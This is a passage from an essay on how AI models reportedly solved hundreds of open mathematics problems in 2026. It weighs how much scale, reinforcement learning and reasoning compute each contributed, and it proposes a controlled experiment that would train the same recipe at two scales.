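The largest batch came on October 6, when OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model solved 63 percent of the problems completely and special cases of another 27 percent. One paper proved that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, a large step toward the Riemann hypothesis, which was settled about six weeks later. The mathematician Tim Santens said he had thought such a result was "complete science fiction" (Proofs and Prompts, *100+ reactions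 to 100+ solutions*, 2026).

These results contradict several of the skeptics' claims, including that language models make too many mistakes for serious mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes mathematicians who had dismissed the models for this reason before the Olympiad results of 2025, and djbinder recalls people mocking models that couldn't reliably multiply. The worry was reasonable, because if a proof has 1,000 steps and a model gets each one right 99 percent of the time, the whole proof is right about once in 23,000 attempts.

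Only 21 percent of OpenAI's October results were counterexamples, which can be a matter of searching widely. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. These figures are evidence against the view that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. The AI results are also further evidence against nost's expectation that larger models would not be smart in any way that GPT-3 wasn't.

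They do not contradict the narrower claim, made by both Marcus and Chollet, that larger pretraining runs alone would not be enough. For example, a larger model that gets each step of the 1,000-step proof right 99.99 percent of the time would complete the proof 90 percent of the time. But a model could do as well without being larger if it had learned through reinforcement learning to check its work and go back when it finds a mistake. Mathematics suits that kind of training unusually well because a computer can check many of the answers.

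Inference compute may also explain some of the results. Leech and colleagues estimate that a typical October result took 1 to 20 million tokens and cost $100 to $1,000. That rules out huge teams of agents for most of the problems, but it is still a very long time to think by 2024 standards. The model made progress on roughly one in eleven of the about 4,000 problems OpenAI had posed, and the company published its prompts for only ten.

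Lean, a proof checker, probably contributed less to the discoveries than Marcus suggested. In an earlier batch of ten problems, covered in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model formalized its arguments after finding them, and the search for all ten solutions would have cost only about $2,000. This suggests that the neural network did the hard part. But OpenAI has not said how much compute it used to train that network, or how much each stage of training contributed to its skill.

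### One recipe, two scales

A laboratory could measure the effect of scale directly by training two models with the same recipe, one with 10²⁵ operations and one with 10²⁷. As in the bet with a fixed method, only the amounts would change. The recipe would have to include rules for adjusting settings such as the learning rate to the size of the model, since a value that works well at one size can severely harm training at another. The laboratory would also have to avoid training either model on the other's outputs, which excludes many of the small models that companies already sell alongside their large ones.

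Both models would then attempt the same 1,000 unsolved problems, with the same tools and the same budget for each problem. Outsiders would choose the problems after training ended. The budget should be measured in compute, not tokens. If data and parameters grow in proportion, the larger model has ten times as many parameters, so it needs about ten times as much compute to generate each token. A budget that lets it generate 10 million tokens would let the smaller model generate about 100 million. If both models generated the same number of tokens, the larger one would use about ten times the inference compute, and some of its advantage might come from that.

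If the larger model solved 90 problems and the smaller one 30, a hundredfold increase in training compute would have tripled the number of problems solved under this recipe. If they solved 90 and 80, most of the ability would have come from the recipe and the reasoning time, and the remaining gap could be due to chance. The smaller model might also fail because it was too weak for reinforcement learning to start working. That would be an effect of scale, but one that appears only in combination with the method.

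To find out how much the new methods depend on scale, the laboratory would need to train a second pair of models with an old recipe, as in the top row of the invented table. It probably won't, because the larger of the two would cost about as much as a flagship model and perform worse. For the first pair, a laboratory already planning to train the larger model would spend only about 1 percent more on training to add the smaller one, and it could publish both results without revealing the recipe.
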